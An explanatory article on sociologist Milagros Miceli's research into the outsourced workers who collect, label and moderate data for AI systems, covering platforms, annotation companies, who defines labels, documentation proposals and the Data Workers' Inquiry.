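# Milagros Miceli on the data workers behind AI, and the DAIR Institute's critique of AGI narratives

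## Who is Milagros Miceli, and what is data work?

Milagros Miceli is a sociologist and computer scientist in Berlin who studies the people who produce, label and check the data behind artificial intelligence. Most current AI systems are built with machine learning, in which software learns patterns from many examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. People have to collect those examples and, for many purposes, label what each one shows. AI developers buy much of this labour from contractors and websites, whose workers often live in countries such as Argentina, Venezuela, Kenya and India. Miceli investigates their working conditions and how those conditions affect the data. She also leads the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own workplaces. She and colleagues argue that predictions of superhuman AI draw attention away from these workers.

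### Training and posts

Miceli came to data work from outside computing. According to *Milagros Miceli*, a speaker biography on the film-teaching site Sundance Collab, she studied sociology and communication science in Buenos Aires, then earned a bachelor's degree at Berlin's University of the Arts, a master's in sociology at Humboldt University and a doctorate in computer science at the Technical University of Berlin. In 2018 she joined the Weizenbaum Institute, a research institute in Berlin, where everyone else in her research group was a computer scientist. Interviewed for the institute's *Data workers* (2024), she recalled wondering what she could contribute, since she had never worked in technology. Her colleagues were studying the harms of AI and building tools to reduce bias or explain a model's outputs, while she wanted to know who was behind the systems. She started with data scientists,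 then noticed that many in the field were ignoring the workers who prepared the data.

Her dissertation, *Whose Truth?* (2022), concerns "ground-truth data", the examples whose labels developers treat as correct when they train and test a model. Her doctorate is in computer science, but she told the Weizenbaum Institute that she remains "first and foremost a sociologist" in her methods and her questions about hierarchy and power. She now heads the institute's research group "Data, Algorithmic Systems, and Ethics". According to its web page of the same name, the group combines computer modelling with interviews and ethnography (long observation on site), and one of its central questions is how working conditions influence training data. *TIME* included her in its 2025 list of the hundred most influential people in AI, as the institute announced in *Milagros Miceli among TIME's 100 Most Influential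 People in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Miceli is also Research Lead at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), according to its profile page *Milagros Miceli*. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru launched DAIR on 2 December 2021, a year after Google dismissed her as co-lead of its Ethical AI team. Gebru's DAIR biography attributes the dismissal to her having raised discrimination in the workplace, while SiliconANGLE's *AI researcher Timnit Gebru launches Distributed AI Research Institute* (2021) reported that Google managers had asked her to retract a paper on the dangers of large language models. DAIR's founding announcement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), presents the institute as a place where researchers can set their own agenda, rooted in their own communities and free of the influence of large technology companies. Four foundations, including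 Ford and MacArthur, funded the launch, and The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru’s new lab challenge big tech’s control over AI research?* (2021) put the budget at $3.7 million. Gebru said at the launch that "AI needs to be brought back down to earth," and DAIR later made a similar argument in criticizing talk about artificial general intelligence.

### Four kinds of task

The fullest definition of data work in Miceli's writing comes from *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022), a study of outsourced workers in Argentina and Venezuela. It defines data work as the labour of collecting, curating, classifying, labelling and verifying data, in this case for machine learning. Taken literally, that includes a doctor who marks tumours on scans and anyone who picks out the traffic lights in a website's "I am not a robot" test. Miceli and Posada therefore narrow the term to the work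 that organisations outsource. The narrower sense is more useful here because a hospital doctor and a worker paid a few cents per task have little in common as employees.

Miceli and Posada sort the tasks using a scheme adapted from *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (2020) by Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, three sociologists of digital labour who did their fieldwork in France in 2017 and 2018. The scheme has three functions: preparing an AI system, verifying it and impersonating it. Miceli and Posada split preparation into data generation and data annotation, which makes four types.

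In data generation, workers produce new data from their own surroundings. One task offered $2.50 for a photograph of a document showing the worker's glasses prescription. Other tasks were for pictures of family members, including children. The workers Miceli and Posada interviewed liked these tasks because photographs, video and audio paid a few dollars per file, while collecting facts from websites paid a few cents per assignment, and their need for money outweighed any worry about privacy.

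Annotation is the most common type of data work. The worker receives an item and picks a label for it from a fixed set. A typical task showed a piece of text and asked whether it was "Sexually Explicit, Suggestive, Non-Sexual". An algorithm learns from many of these labeled items how to label new ones. Gray and Suri (2019) give another example in *Ghost Work*. Before a search engine can find pictures of a "camelback couch", it needs at least a few hundred pictures of couches with that label. Justin, a stay-at-home father who supplied such labels, did not know what a camelback couch was and had to spend a long time looking up such terms before he could answer.

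Algorithmic verification comes later, once a system is producing results. In Miceli and Posada's example, the worker sees two lists of up to eight search suggestions and decides which is better. Verification overlaps with annotation, since the corrections can serve as new training data. Tubaro and colleagues interviewed a transcriber who checked a voice assistant's transcripts against recordings of people talking to it and corrected the errors. She understood that engineers would use her corrections to prevent the same mistakes.

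The remaining type is impersonation, in which a person does work that the user believes a machine is doing. A large social media company asked workers to play an assistant, answering from a prepared set of facts after the user opened the conversation. This was the only such task that Miceli and Posada found. Yet a year later, in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, Williams and Miceli (2023) wrote that the practice "is not rare". They cited documented cases, such as workers in Madagascar who watched security footage for supposedly intelligent cameras. Their figure for how common the practice is has weaker support. It comes from an investment firm's survey of 2,830 European start-ups with a reputation for AI, which found no evidence of AI in 40 per cent of them. A company can exaggerate its technology and run on ordinary software, so the survey does not show how many relied on hidden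 workers.

### Platforms and outsourcing companies

Requesters, the companies and research teams that order data work, usually buy it in one of two ways. The first is through a data work platform, a website that splits a job into small tasks and distributes them to people working from home. The best-known is Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and is named after an eighteenth-century chess "machine" with a human player inside. A programmer can send tasks to its workers with a few lines of code, and payment is automatic. The platform treats workers as independent contractors and pays them by the task, so they earn nothing for time spent finding tasks or reading instructions. Miceli told the Weizenbaum Institute that she had seen instructions of up to 90 pages. She also described mass rejections, in which a requester who dislikes the results refuses to pay but keeps the data.

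The alternative to a platform is a business process outsourcing (BPO) company, a contractor that takes over part of another firm's operations. BPO companies generally have offices, shifts and managers, and many specialise in one kind of data or one field of application. They charge much more per item than platforms, but Miceli and Posada found that many machine learning firms still choose them because they expect better data and can talk directly to a manager. Some BPO companies, including the Argentine one in Miceli's fieldwork, practise impact sourcing, which means they deliberately hire people from poor or marginalised groups and present this as a social benefit, while also offering clients low prices.

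For workers, the difference is mostly in who gives the orders. On a platform, software assigns tasks and can lock people out for low scores. The Venezuelan platform workers could not tell a requester that an instruction made no sense, while a BPO worker can at least ask a team leader. The two arrangements can overlap. Kala, an engineering graduate in Bangalore whom Gray and Suri interviewed, worked from her bedroom on Microsoft's internal task platform but got access through an outsourcing company.

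### Human judgement in a chatbot

Most of the tasks described so far supported search engines, online shops and self-driving cars. Chatbots also need human judgement at several points. A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which requires no labels. To turn it into an assistant, developers have people write good answers to sample requests, then train the model to imitate those answers.

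The next step is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot produces two or more answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer *A* a score *r*(*A*). In the usual version, they fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring *A* to *B* equals 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*))), so equal scores mean an even chance and a wide gap means near certainty. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. A rater may see a few thousand answers, but the reward model extends the pattern of those ratings to millions of others. Because raters choose according to what the requester has told them to prefer, those instructions also shape the scores of answers no rater has seen.

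People also sort harmful text so that software can learn to recognise and filter it. OpenAI bought this work for ChatGPT from Sama, an outsourcing company with workers in Kenya. Williams and Miceli report that the Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour for reading material that included descriptions of child sexual abuse, suicide and torture, while contractors in the United States received $15 an hour for work on the same product. Users also provide judgements, without pay, whenever they click thumbs up or thumbs down.

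Tubaro and colleagues argued that developers' need for people to do this work is structural, because each advance changes the tasks rather than abolishing them: once computers could tell a dog from a cat, clients wanted every pixel of a street scene labelled. Their evidence predates ChatGPT, however, and language models have since taken on some of the labelling. *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), a set of teaching slides, lists these models among those that label training data today, alongside crowdworkers, graduate students and specialists such as doctors and lawyers. People are therefore still involved, as Tubaro and colleagues expected, though the list doesn't show what share of the labelling they do.

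### Miceli among the students of hidden labour

By the time Miceli published her first fieldwork in 2020, other researchers had already studied this workforce. Mary Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist, coined the term "ghost work" for the human labour behind apps, websites and AI systems that is hard to see and that companies often hide on purpose. Their book draws on a five-year study with more than 200 interviews and tens of thousands of survey responses, according to a review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell. One of their subjects, Joan in Houston, made about $40 in a ten-hour day, partly by judging pictures that social media users had flagged as offensive. Gray and Suri call on-demand work neither inherently good nor bad, but they object that it has no settled legal status and that the people who benefit from it cannot see it.

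Sarah T. Roberts studied a related occupation, the screening of social media posts, which she named commercial content moderation. Akgul (2019), in *Book Review*, summarises Roberts's eight years of fieldwork, with interviews from Silicon Valley to Manila. Roberts found moderators in four settings: in-house teams, boutique firms, call centres and microlabour websites. In the Philippines she met workers whose quota had risen from 100 to 150 items an hour. Antonio Casilli and Paola Tubaro study "micro-work", their term for small paid online tasks, and tie it more closely to AI than the others do. In *Micro-work, Artificial Intelligence and the Automotive Industry* (2019), they traced it to carmakers, which are among the largest clients. Their research group has since studied other countries, most recently in *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2026). Rahman and Sultana (2025),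 in *Ghostcrafting AI*, applied Gray and Suri's idea to Bangladesh in an eight-month ethnography of platform workers.

These studies deal mainly with how data work affects the people who do it, while Miceli asks how the organisation of that work affects the data. She told the Weizenbaum Institute that when she began, two groups of researchers were writing about data work without talking to each other. Labour sociologists wrote about wages and conditions but not about the resulting datasets. Computer scientists wrote about the datasets, and many regarded annotators' personal opinions as a contaminant to be kept out. Miceli thinks this view worsens working conditions, because a company that sees its workers as carriers of bias will watch and restrict them more closely.

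In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) argue from fieldwork at two annotation companies that clients and managers largely decide what the data mean before an annotator sees them. The paper credits earlier work that looked beyond the individual annotator to vague guidelines and training, and adds an analysis of the hierarchy that determines who may define a category and who risks losing pay by questioning it. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) turned this into a research programme in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*. The phrase "studying up" comes from Laura Nader, who urged her fellow anthropologists to study the powerful as well as the poor. In data work, that means studying the requesters. The three consider research on bias useful but too narrow.

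A related practical claim is that treating workers better would produce better data. Supporting it requires a different kind of evidence than interviews and observation provide. In April 2024 Miceli said her group was trying to measure whether higher pay, or instructions in a worker's own language, changes how well the resulting models perform, and she remarked that engineers "read numbers".

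## Who decides what the labels in AI data mean?

Miceli argues that clients mostly decide what the labels mean, and that annotators seldom notice there was anything to decide. She first reached this conclusion in a 2020 study, for which she and her colleagues spent several weeks in June and July 2019 at two annotation companies that practised impact sourcing. The one in Buenos Aires employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from slums and very poor neighbourhoods, and paid them $1.70 an hour, then Argentina's legal minimum wage. In Sofia, three salaried employees managed about 60 freelancers, nearly all of them refugees or migrants from the Middle East, and usually paid them by the picture. The researchers interviewed 24 people. Most were annotators and managers at the two companies, and the rest worked at similar firms in Iraq, Kenya and India or at a Berlin company that buys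 labelled images.

### Faces in Sofia, vehicles in Buenos Aires

One of the Sofia projects was for a facial recognition model for mobile phones. The pictures resembled those on someone's phone, such as selfies, a couple, and a child holding a cat. The client's instructions fitted into an email. Annotators had to draw a box around each face and mark it as male or female, as a baby, a child, an adult or an old person (65 and over), and as "Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino, Afroamerican". They could choose freely only the five keywords for each image. The client's categories included no separate label for people from the Middle East, where nearly all of the company's workers came from.

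Miceli and colleagues kept asking how anyone could tell such things from a photograph, but the annotators saw no difficulty. Ali, who managed the project, zoomed in on the skin around one person's eyes to show how he recognised someone over 65. "Everything is clear!" he said. No annotator had brought him a question about the task. Eva, the company's founder, considered the project controversial, but she did not know where the pictures came from or whether the people in them had agreed to this use. She doubted that clients would spend money on questions of bias, and said of them that when a label was in doubt, "we usually obey everything that they say".

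In Buenos Aires, the researchers watched a team work without such instructions. A large local corporation wanted the vehicles in a gas station's video counted and classified, and it left the categories to the annotators. Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst sat down with the first hour of footage. They agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and wondered whether an ambulance needed its own category. The freedom made them uneasy. Nati, the quality analyst, described their method: "We try to guess what the client would value the most".

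This project is weaker evidence for Miceli's reading than it first appears, because the corporation had given several companies the same test and planned to sign a contract with the best. Any bidder would have tried to guess its wishes. The reviewer, Elisabeth, had been certain of her own interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it, and she then concluded that "I had been wrong all along". Her remark supports Miceli's reading better, because she had changed her mind about what was correct, as well as about what to submit.

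Many annotators also did not know what their labels were for. Ali had supervised the outlining of scratches and dents in photographs of damaged cars without knowing what product the client was building, and said he did not ask. Miceli told Garabano (2023), in *Trabajadores de la inteligencia artificial*, about an Afghan worker in Bulgaria who asked her what "machine learning" meant. This uncertainty matters more when the use might be military. Miceli later wrote about Syrian data workers for UntoldMag under the title "I hope this isn't for weapons". The quotation expresses a fear about the work's purpose but does not establish what it was, and workers who cannot find out the purpose cannot refuse on those grounds.

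### Symbolic power

Miceli and colleagues used the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's concept of symbolic power to explain why workers objected so rarely. Symbolic power is the authority to impose meanings that other people accept as part of the natural order. Bourdieu calls the classifications imposed this way "arbitrary" because they follow from the interests of whoever is in a position to classify, and nothing in nature requires them. The power works best when people accept the authority as legitimate and don't see that its categories could have been different.

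The researchers found that workers took both the labels and the client's authority for granted. Most annotators called the labels self-evident. Annotators also assumed that people higher up knew better which label was right, and even those who disagreed thought that whoever pays may decide. These beliefs leave little room for dispute, because workers do not ask who chose a label that seems obvious to them. When they have doubts, they send the question up from reviewer to team leader to quality analyst to client. At both companies, this was more common than discussion among annotators. Managers accordingly defined quality as doing what the client expects.

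The interviews are less certain evidence of what workers believed. Many of the Sofia annotators spoke limited English, the language of the interviews, and Miceli and colleagues acknowledge that some simplified their statements. An annotator who said "It's easy" may have believed it, or may have been giving a visitor at work a simple answer in limited English. The founder had also helped select the interviewees. The researchers chose companies with traditional management because hierarchies are easier to see there, and they expected tensions over power to be more prominent among vulnerable workers. A study designed this way can show how a hierarchy determines what a label means, but not how often that happens across the industry.

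Several workers also found the hierarchy helpful, saying that clear instructions and fewer categories made the job easier, especially under short deadlines. Miceli and colleagues accept that standardisation is not harmful in itself, but they object to leaving it entirely to commercial interests, with so many people involved that nobody is answerable for the result.

### Instructions, practices and tools

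Platforms have no team leader to pass a question upwards, so the 2020 findings might not have applied to them. In 2022, Miceli and Posada extended the research to three platforms operating in Venezuela, which they gave the pseudonyms Clickrating, Tasksource and Workerhub. They collected 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews, 41 of them with data workers.

Miceli and Posada take their framework from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who used the word *dispositif* for a network of statements, practices, institutions and objects that makes a certain way of behaving seem normal. A prison is one example, since it consists of laws and routines as well as walls. They looked for three components in data work: what people write and say, what they do, and the physical or digital objects that embody the rules.

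The Argentine part of this study does not independently confirm the earlier one. The contractor, now called Alamo, is evidently the same Buenos Aires company. Nati and Elisabeth appear again, as do the managers from Bulgaria, Iraq, Kenya and India, and Eva's explanation of why labels must be consistent recurs almost word for word. The 2020 paper quotes Eva as saying that the client's interpretation is usually the one that makes sense, while the later work attributes nearly the same sentence to most workers in Argentina. Miceli and Posada added online fieldwork at Alamo up to February 2021, but the new evidence is mainly from Venezuela.

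A year earlier, Miceli and Posada had published a preliminary analysis of the instructions, *Wisdom for the Crowd* (2021). They contrasted the instructions with the "wisdom of crowds", the idea that a diverse group of people judging independently can solve a problem well together. Requesters wanted workers to apply the requesters' categories rather than judge independently, and many of these categories came from the United States. Self-driving car tasks listed North American road signs and animals that made little sense to workers in Latin America. In the fuller study, the examples of a "mail truck" showed only US Postal Service vehicles, and "foreign language" meant any language except English.

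Such assumptions matter more when the labels describe people. In one task, workers had to label a face as "White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian, Ambiguous" and could choose the last option only if they could not identify the person's race. Many of the Latin American workers found that these categories did not fit how they thought about race. Gonzalo, who labelled hate speech on Workerhub, said that a sentence such as "kick the latinos out" would not count as hateful under the requester's rules, though a Latino would read it differently. Another image showed cartoon figures in Jewish skullcaps inside an oven. Miceli and Posada considered it plainly antisemitic, but workers were instructed not to label this kind of content as racist. The researchers trace several of these definitions to the groups that US law protects and suggest that requesters were guarding against legal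 risk.

These examples come from an uneven collection of 210 documents. Of these, 152 were from the platform for self-driving cars, 32 from the one for content moderation, 20 from the one for search engines and only six from the Argentine company. The findings about written instructions therefore apply almost entirely to platforms, and the documents on hate speech are a small part of the total. The collection is also not a representative sample of instructions, because workers shared some of the documents and the researchers found others online.

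The practices that Miceli and Posada describe depend on the workers' need for money. Venezuelan platform workers earned about $20 a week on average, when the national minimum wage was, by Miceli and Posada's figure, around $1 a month. The platforms paid workers only once they had earned a minimum of $5 to $12, and anyone banned before then lost the balance. Some instructions included a warning that low-quality answers would lead to a ban and no pay. Olivia, a Tasksource worker with diabetes, paid for her insulin from these earnings and felt she could not risk losing access. Carolina said she could not choose among tasks because so few reached Venezuela. New Tasksource workers first took an unpaid week-long course called a "boot camp". One of them, Cecilia, said the trainers told them that "you have to think like a machine and not like a human".

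In *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, an extract from his book on Venezuelan data workers, Posada (2026) follows one family through the same period. A 13-year-old boy opened the first account and made 18 cents by labelling street scenes on an old school computer. His father soon joined him, and then the rest of the family. In December 2020 the family made $20 in one day, but by the following summer they were no longer earning the $5 a week that the platform required for a payout. Their story also shows that a requester may know little about who labels its data, since two of these workers were children.

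Software enforces the instructions through menus and scores. On all three platforms, workers could neither add a label to the list nor suggest one. Miceli and Posada describe three automatic checks on workers' accuracy. The platform shows a worker the same item again later and treats a changed answer as a sign of careless work. It mixes in items whose "correct" label the requester has already set. It also compares workers' answers and treats the most common one as right. The evidence for this third check comes partly from earlier research on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A worker named Juan said he had a high accuracy score, but he lost his account and his unpaid earnings and never learned why.

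A requester can learn from comparing workers' answers only if the workers answered independently. The Venezuelan workers did not always do so. Because the instructions were in English or poorly machine-translated, they wrote one another guides in Spanish, which also helped them stay close to the majority answer. High agreement may then mean only that many workers used the same guide. However, the researchers found their interviewees through the online groups where these guides circulate, so the study probably overstates how many workers have such support.

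Miceli and Posada also argue that the goal of the arrangement is to produce compliant workers. Much of what they observed has a simpler explanation, which is that a model cannot learn a category that each annotator understands differently. Cecilia's trainers sensibly justified their rule by saying that a self-driving car must distinguish a police car from an ordinary one. That defence does not work for the race labels. Even if every worker followed the scheme perfectly and the labels were consistent, the requester would still have chosen which races exist and assumed that a photograph reveals them.

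### Power instead of bias

This difference between consistent labels and justified ones is central to *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, a commentary in which Miceli and colleagues argue that researchers talk about bias when they should be talking about power. They begin with Facebook's "real name" policy, under which the company cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans in 2015 after an algorithm failed to recognise their names as real. Miceli and colleagues agree that the problem is partly bias, because the training data contained too few Indigenous names. But adding more names does not settle who may decide what a real name is, or whether the site needs such a policy at all.

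They make a similar point about facial analysis. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial gender classifiers and found that darker-skinned women were up to 44 times more likely to be misclassified than lighter-skinned men. More varied training pictures could narrow that gap, but people still would not know where the new pictures came from or who labelled them. A more accurate system could also make police surveillance of Black people more effective.

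Miceli and colleagues mainly criticize research on annotator bias. They say it assumes that each item has a true label, that workers are free enough to depart from it, and that workers' own judgement makes the data worse. The fieldwork provides the most direct evidence against the second assumption. Melba, one of the Venezuelan annotators, was a retired woman whose monthly pension was worth $1, less than the price of half a dozen eggs. Someone in her position risks a great deal by departing from the instructions. Miceli and colleagues would rather treat disagreement as useful information, because a worker who objects to a label may have found a fault in the task.

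The claim that data never represent an absolute truth is harder to defend, and Miceli and colleagues' argument does not depend on it. Buolamwini and Gebru could count misclassified faces only by comparing the software's answers with labels they considered better. Gonzalo, too, objects that the requester's definition of hate was wrong, not merely that it was someone else's. Miceli and colleagues could still ask who decides while accepting that some decisions are more accurate than others. They leave room for this by calling for dialogue between research on bias and research on power.

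*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* concluded that clients' interpretations mostly override those of workers. *How Data Workers Shape Datasets* (2025) challenges that conclusion more directly. Its interviews and observations, which covered freelancers as well as employees of BPO companies, showed that workers' social positions influenced how they collected and labelled images of people. Social biases could enter the data when the client's instructions did not address these differences in social position.

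The two results are compatible if one separates writing the list of labels from choosing among them. The client in Sofia decided that there were seven ethnicities, but an annotator still had to decide which faces were "Latino". Miceli's fieldwork gives strong evidence about the list, but it doesn't measure how annotators choose from it, because nobody gave the same faces and instructions to annotators from different backgrounds and compared the results. Such a test could show how much of the variation in labels comes from the workers and how much disappears when a requester rewrites the instructions. Without it, Miceli and colleagues can reasonably say that worker bias is an incomplete explanation, but not how much it matters.

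Miceli's own fieldwork only briefly follows the call to study requesters, who gave eight of the 55 interviews in the later study. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) examines requesters more closely and reports that they relied on improvised qualification tasks and untested assumptions about who workers are and what they can do. Some of the influence Miceli attributes to requesters may therefore be careless rather than calculated. Her point still holds, because the categories requesters choose enter the dataset whether or not they chose them deliberately.

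### Does impact sourcing help the workers?

Contractors that practise impact sourcing can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that they hire people whom other employers reject. Miceli does not accept this defence. She told Garabano that companies go where war, disaster or poverty has left people few options, present the work as a kindness, and then exploit them and pay them very little. A manager at Alamo said the company preferred not to hire candidates whose interviews suggested they could find a job elsewhere. This policy supports both views, because it directs jobs to the people who need them most and gives the company a workforce that cannot easily leave.

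Miceli's own fieldwork includes much evidence in the companies' favour. Most of the contractors she met in Sofia were satisfied with their pay and flexible hours, though many wanted steadier work. Alamo paid regular salaries with benefits, which is unusual in the industry, and its workers spoke proudly of having a desk job after generations of informal cleaning or construction work. Nati rose at Alamo from annotator to reviewer and then quality analyst, although Miceli and Posada write that data workers get no opportunity to rise. But Alamo's salaries left workers far below the poverty line in a year of about 54 per cent inflation. The company also doesn't deserve all the credit for the permanent contracts, because workers had organised to demand them.

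A randomised trial of Sama, the outsourcing company in Kenya that later worked on ChatGPT, gives much better evidence than interviews of what these people would have earned otherwise. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, followed 1,115 applicants to a free ten-day course in digital work. By lottery, 281 were put in a control group, 286 were offered the course alone, and 548 were offered the course with a referral for a job at Sama. About two and a half years later, the people with a referral earned 37 per cent more than the control group, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. The earnings gain was 60 per cent for women and 26 per cent for men. Only about half of the people with a referral had ever worked at Sama, so the gain for those it hired was larger than the average.

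People who took the course without a referral saw no such gain. After 16 months they were earning less than the control group, perhaps because they were holding out for digital jobs that did not come. The benefit came from the job itself. According to *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, the average salary was 2.5 times the formal minimum wage. People with a referral also had 59 per cent more savings than the control group.

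This is stronger evidence about income than anything in Miceli's studies, and it contradicts the idea that such jobs leave workers no better off, but it does not settle whether the companies exploit them. Atkin and colleagues put the average pay at $301 a month, including benefits, for about 22 nine-hour shifts, or roughly $1.50 an hour. Most applicants could expect far less elsewhere, though clients in rich countries would have to pay far more at home. The jobs are a success if judged by the workers' alternatives, but Miceli judges them by how the proceeds and the power are divided. On that view, an employer can improve a person's life and still take advantage of how few choices that person has. The economists' last surveys also date from 2020, and the tasks they list, such as image tagging and data classification, differ from the filtering of harmful text that Sama later did for OpenAI.

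## How has Miceli tried to give data workers a say?

In 2020, Miceli and colleagues found that annotation companies recorded little about who made which decision, or why. They proposed that every dataset come with a record of whose product the labels serve, whose reasoning the categories reflect, who settled disagreements, and who decided whether a label was correct. Miceli later designed such records with data workers. In 2024 she launched the Data Workers' Inquiry, which pays workers to do the research themselves.

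### Why few companies keep such records

Computer scientists had already designed forms for describing datasets. The "datasheets" that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed, for instance, ask whether a dataset sorts people by race, age or gender. In *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) call this helpful but insufficient. In one of their cases, a Western European maker of identification systems ordered photographs of faces from the Sofia company in five "ethnicities": Caucasian, African, Middle Eastern, Latin American and Asian. A datasheet could list all five without anyone having to explain who chose them or whether the people collecting the photographs agreed.

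They propose reflexive documentation instead. Reflexivity is another idea from Bourdieu, who wanted researchers to examine how their own position shapes what they take for granted. For a dataset, this means that everyone involved examines three things together: their standing relative to one another, the assumptions of the field (such as the belief that a face reveals a race), and the idea that engineers are separate from the world they describe. Ideally, a refugee who earns a few cents per picture could then question an engineer's categories.

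The thirty interviews behind the proposal mostly show why companies would resist it. Sixteen came from the 2019 fieldwork, and most of the others were with managers at large annotation companies and with engineers who buy labelled images. The buyers were the least inclined to document anything. Andre, an engineer at an American start-up that makes scanners for contaminated hands, said the company had more valuable things to do. Emmanuel, who works on waste sorting in Barcelona, said he could not miss a deadline to write documentation. Nati, in Buenos Aires, illustrated the cost for contractors with the example of a client who buys eighty hours of work, twenty of which would go on documentation. Clients also keep details of their products secret. Anna, an intern who audited the Sofia company, said it might document more openly "if the customer demands it," but she had never heard of a customer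 doing so.

The 2020 study attributes the lack of ethical safeguards to costs that clients "cannot or will not bear". A start-up may lack the staff, while a large corporation can afford the hours but chooses not to pay for them, and the interviews do not show which is more common. Miceli and colleagues argue that keeping records also benefits companies, which can retain know-how when workers leave and prove what a client ordered. Some interviewees agreed that laws and regulations would be an excellent incentive, though the researchers warn that a legal requirement could turn into form-filling.

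Records can also harm the people they are meant to help. At the Buenos Aires company, a checker noted who had made each mistake, even when the team fixed it before the client noticed.

### What workers wanted to know

In the next study, *Documenting Data Production Processes*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022) asked workers what a record should contain. They combined 33 interviews with five online workshops, which they held for the same two companies in October and November 2021. They provided interpreters and paid workshop participants €15 an hour.

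By then the Buenos Aires company was documenting its projects in wikis, partly at the researchers' suggestion, and this had made more work for its staff. Pablo, a team leader, said they had gone "from not documenting at all to documenting everything". But many data workers could not open the complete wikis because managers restricted access to protect clients' secrets. Some did not know they could look up other projects there.

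The Sofia company had meanwhile passed most of its projects on to workers in Syria recruited by a local partner. Thirteen of them took part, along with three clients, researchers at a Nordic university who were developing an alarm for people falling into a harbour. In a role play, the clients wrote down what a data worker would need to know, listing label types, difficult cases and the precision required. The workers added that they would also need to know how much they would earn, what harm the data might do to the people in it, and whether the material would be disturbing.

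On the last day, the Syrian workers met without managers or clients and went from discussing documentation to discussing a living wage. Managers split each project's payment equally among the team, regardless of how much each person had done, and workers had no say in how many people would share it.

The researchers turned these discussions into a list of questions. Workers wanted to know who the requester was, where the data came from, what the client would use them for, how hard the task was and what it paid each person. The four questions in the 2020 proposal also covered the purpose of the labels but left out pay. Workers' priorities varied with their type of contract. The Syrian workers, who were paid by the project, put wages first. The salaried workers in Buenos Aires cared more about what the client expected, because that affected their performance reviews.

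Managers, clients and workers need different things from the same project record, so Miceli and colleagues describe it as a boundary object. Several groups can use a boundary object in their own ways, but it keeps enough common content to connect them. One of their examples is a city map, on which a botanist looks for gardens and an official for political boundaries. Similarly, a client could check the quality standards in the record, while a worker could check the pay and add an objection. The researchers would keep conflicting views in the record rather than require the groups to agree.

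The study does not show whether any client acted on such a record, or whether pay or data improved. The companies also influenced who could take part. Managers in Buenos Aires repeatedly declined to invite a client and turned down a session for workers alone. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues raise a broader objection to participatory documentation in *Power to the People?* (2022). Writing about another scheme, the Data Card Playbook, they point out that organisers who mainly want a better dataset give participants fixed roles and tasks. Miceli's workshops were more flexible, but she still invited the Syrian workers to discuss documentation when their main concern was money.

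### The Data Workers' Inquiry

By 2023 Miceli doubted the point of her publications. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, she writes that she had "built a career on those data workers' stories", but that her research had not changed their working conditions. She wanted workers to tell these stories themselves and to use the research to organise. Funders hesitated to pay for a project in which workers might name their employers and organise against them. Gebru, at DAIR, was the first to offer help.

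Workers' Inquiry as a Research Methodology (WIRM) goes back to a list of 100 questions that Karl Marx addressed to French workers in 1880. Marx believed that only workers could fully describe their conditions, but he wrote the questions himself. In WIRM, data workers choose their own questions and become "community researchers". Miceli, Dinika and colleagues describe how this works in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*.

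The organisers first recruit data workers, largely through people they already know, and discuss the risks with them. They pay €35 an hour, the rate for an entry-level researcher at a German university. Each person works 50 to 70 hours over two to three months, earning roughly €1,750 to €2,450. The Data Workers' Inquiry's *Our Methodology* gives the upper limit as four months. The organisers then provide training in research methods, a personal adviser and a budget for paying interviewees and artists. The community researchers interview or survey their colleagues, analyse the results and choose a format, such as a report, a comic, a podcast or a film. Local lawyers check every piece before publication. Each piece appears under the worker's name or anonymously, with a licence that allows journalists and teachers to reuse it without interviewing the worker again.

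Botlhokwa Ranta, one of the community researchers, had moderated content for Facebook's owner, Meta, at Sama in Nairobi. She joined with three colleagues, but after the group disagreed and split up, she decided to study migrant women like herself. *The Unknown Women of Content Moderation* (Ranta, 2024) is a zine, a small self-published magazine, that tells the stories of eight women under pseudonyms. It covers physical, psychological and sexual abuse, to which the women were more vulnerable because they depended on work visas. The randomised trial at Sama does not contradict these accounts, because the economists measured applicants' earnings and employment, not how migrant women fared at the company.

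Sama cut more than 200 moderators' jobs in Nairobi in January 2023, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inside the hidden battles of Africa's gig workers*. Through her inquiry, Ranta learned that a group of dismissed workers, mostly migrant women, were stranded in the city with unpaid rent and expiring visas. She and the organisers set up a fund with partner organisations, and eleven women used it to obtain passports and travel home.

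Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan also wrote about Meta's moderators in Nairobi. Her report describes their psychological trauma and drug dependency, and covers the 2020–2022 war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. In Miceli's summary, social media companies hired too few moderators and neglected their mental health, so genocidal content spread, which led to harms including the lynching of civilians. Moderators are well placed to describe their workload and the posts they saw, but it is harder to establish that more moderators would have prevented particular killings, since that also depends on who read the posts and what else drove the violence. Gebrekidan has since written a second inquiry, on TikTok's safety workers in London.

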